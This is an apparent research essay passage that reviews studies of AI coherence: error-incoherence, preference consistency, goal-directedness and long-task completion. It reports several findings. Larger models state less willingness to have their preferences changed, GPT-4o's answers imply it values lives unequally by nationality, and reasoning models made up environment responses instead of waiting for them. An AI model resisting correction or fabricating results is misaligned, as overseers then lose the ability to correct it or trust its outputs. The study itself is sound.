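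RobertM also imagined a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Almost all of its error is variance, but the total error is so small that the model nearly always does exactly what it is aiming to do. Sohl-Dickstein thought this would be a much better position, because any unintended goals the model pursued would vary between copies of the model and over time.

The measure supports only the part about copies, because it compares separate attempts. In a reply made on their behalf, the paper's authors acknowledged this gap and proposed calling what they had measured "cross-sample error-consistency". They distinguished it from how often a model errs and from whether the errors within a single run are related. For a long-running agent, the consistency of errors within a run probably matters most.

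The authors then revised both texts. They now mostly use the term "error-incoherence" in the paper, and they specify in their blog post that the measure concerns only the makeup of the errors. In one heading, they replaced the claim that scale does not imply "supercoherence" with the claim that scale does not imply more coherent errors. They also now describe the results in the post as "a piece of evidence" about future failures. Sohl-Dickstein apologized for their haste in writing the original post. One commenter who defended the research still thought a fair summary would present it as "extremely weak evidence" that future systems will be confused more often than they scheme.

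### Why longer runs might be less consistent

Hägele and colleagues state that they did not investigate why error-incoherence grows, either experimentally or theoretically. They offer the rarity of optimizers as a motivating observation, alongside the simpler idea that random errors accumulate over a sequence of steps. Both could be true, but accumulating errors can explain the same pattern without any assumption about the space of dynamical systems.

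Suppose each step of a task adds an independent random error with variance 0.01. In one version of the task, the model also has a fixed squared bias of 1, perhaps because it misread the instructions at the start. In another, every step shifts the result by 0.01 in the same wrong direction.

| Steps | Error-incoherence with a fixed bias | Error-incoherence with a bias that grows at each step |
|---|---|---|
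| 10 | 9% | 91% |
| 100 | 50% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 91% | 9% |

Random errors partly cancel, so their variance grows in proportion to the number of steps, while the squared bias from a consistent error grows with the square of that number and eventually dominates. The measured rise in error-incoherence is what we would expect if random errors accumulate and consistent ones mostly don't, so it can't confirm the rarity argument. The table is also a reason not to extrapolate the trend to much longer tasks, where even a small consistent error could outweigh the random ones.

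### Whether preferences fit together

Coherence in the sense of consistent preferences seems to increase with scale. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested 23 language models on a set of 500 possible events, such as "You receive a pet parrot". A model saw two events at a time and had to say which it preferred. The researchers repeated the questions with the order reversed. They then fitted a model in which the utility of each event $x$ varies randomly around an average $m_x$ with standard deviation $s_x$, and the probability of choosing $x$ over $y$ is

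$$\Phi(d), \qquad d = \frac{m_x - m_y}{\sqrt{s_x^2 + s_y^2}}$$

Here $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. The probability is one half if two events have equal average utilities, and 84% if $d$ is 1.

More capable models fitted this description better. In the largest, fewer than 1% of randomly chosen triples of events formed a cycle, in which the model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Choosing by coin flip would produce cycles in 25% of triples. The larger models also valued a gamble at close to the average value of its outcomes, and they rated situations more highly if these were likely to lead to outcomes they rated highly. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a burning museum, the largest models named their highest-rated option more than 60% of the time.

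Part of the trend may simply come from larger models being less biased toward the first option on a list. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) reports that Llama 3.2 3B always chose the first option in a test of its preferences. The much larger Llama 3.3 70B had a weaker bias, and GPT-4o had little or none. Mazeika and colleagues presented each pair in both orders, so a model that always picks the first option would get a 50% probability for every pair, the same result as a model with no preferences. As this bias weakens, measured preferences will become clearer even if nothing else about the models has changed.

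The basic result has held up on newer models. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the procedure on seven of them, including GPT-5.4-mini, Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, with separate sets of outcomes about religion, animals, countries and policy. The fitted utilities averaged 94.4% accuracy in predicting choices that were left out of the fitting, and never fell below 88.9%. Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, averaged 93.6%, about the same as the much larger DeepSeek-V3.2, so a model no longer has to be large to have consistent preferences of this kind.

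A model can give consistent answers without pursuing a goal. The 2026 paper tested whether the fitted preferences affect what the models do, and describes the result in its subtitle as a "utility-behavior gap". Preferences can also come from the prompt. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, Gemini 3.1 Pro was told to act as a student who wanted the most budget-friendly option, and price alone predicted every choice it made. Its choices were consistent because it was following an instruction, and a different instruction could have made it consistently choose expensive options.

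Mazeika and colleagues' most informative finding about the outcome distribution is that models' utilities became more similar as the models got larger, even across companies. If training drew preferences evenly from all possible rankings of 500 events, the correlation between two models' rankings would be within about 0.09 of zero 95% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that the models agree because they learned from overlapping text. The agreement implies that training produces only a small share of the possible preferences, which is a further reason not to predict an AI's goals by counting the conceivable ones.

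Only some of the shared preferences are reassuring. GPT-4o's answers implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Larger models' answers showed less willingness to have their preferences changed, but also a stronger dislike of outcomes in which an AI gains power by coercion. These are stated preferences, so they don't show what the models would do if they could act on them.

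### Using abilities to reach a goal

A model can fail at a task because it lacks the ability or because it doesn't use the ability it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate these. They use "goal-directedness" in a narrower sense than usual, for the extent to which a model applies its abilities to the goal it has been given:

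$$\mathrm{GD} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[R] - \mathbb{E}[R_{\text{random}}]}{\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{full}}] - \mathbb{E}[R_{\text{random}}]}$$

Here $R$ is the model's actual score, $R_{\text{random}}$ is the score from acting at random, and $R_{\text{full}}$ is the score the model would get if it fully used its abilities. This quantity is close to the coherent fraction in Sohl-Dickstein's formula for effective capability.

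In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The blocks were between 5 and 10 centimetres high, and each measurement of a block had a random error of about 10%. To estimate $R_{\text{full}}$, the researchers separately tested how accurately each model measured a single block, then simulated how tall its towers would be if it always measured that accurately. Two random blocks make a tower of 15 centimetres on average. If a model would average 17 centimetres by using its full ability but actually averages 16.5, its score is 0.75.

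None of the eight models reached the full score of 1 on this task, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close. The models usually fell short because they took too few measurements. A single measurement of an 8-centimetre block has a typical error of 0.8 centimetres, and averaging sixteen measurements reduces that to 0.2. The models took many measurements when measuring was the whole task, but fewer when it was only one step in a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, then measured each one only once. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped somewhat.

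The models ranked in roughly the same order across four tasks, which suggests that goal-directedness in this sense is a fairly stable trait. It wasn't strongly related to ability, so these results support neither the view that more capable models are less coherent nor the opposite. Everitt and colleagues also warn that a model may be balancing the stated goal against others from its training, such as finishing quickly. A low score could mean that the model is pursuing several goals at once, rather than that it is bad at pursuing any. All eight models date from early 2025 or before. The researchers left out reasoning models because these often made up the environment's responses instead of waiting for them.

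In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied how a reasoning model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, navigated small mazes. Its moves became less accurate and more variable as the mazes got larger and more complicated. But rotating or reflecting a maze made no significant difference, so the model was responding to the task and not to incidental features of the layout. When a locked door blocked the path, it fetched the key and reached the goal every time.

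The researchers then removed the door and left the key, which was now useless. The model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves took it closer to the key. The 75% is hard to interpret without knowing how often random mistakes would do the same. Still, when two equally short paths led to the goal, the model took the one with the key about two thirds of the time. This is a small, consistent error about what is worth pursuing, like that of the agent that learned to collect keys instead of opening chests. A test that recorded only whether the model reached the goal would have missed most of it. Arghal and colleagues could also decode a rough map of the maze and some of the planned moves from the model's internal activity, and its actions broadly matched them.

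### Long tasks

The length of the tasks an agent can complete is a measure of absolute coherence, the ability to coordinate many steps toward one purpose. METR, which evaluates AI agents, measures a task's length by the time a skilled person would need to do it. In early 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed about half of the software tasks that take people roughly 50 minutes. By late 2026, agents were often finishing tasks that would take a person a day or more.

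If agents now complete half of the tasks that take people eight hours, and the chance of a fatal error is the same for every minute of human work, that chance has fallen by a factor of nearly ten. A commenter on *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* thought it absurd to suggest that agents become less coherent as they become more capable, given how eager the industry is to improve on METR's measure. The commenter is right about coherence in the absolute sense. Training now commonly produces systems that keep working towards an assigned goal for a long time, whatever share of all dynamical systems they make up. The figures don't show whether the remaining failures are consistent, because a system can become ten times as reliable with any split between bias and variance.
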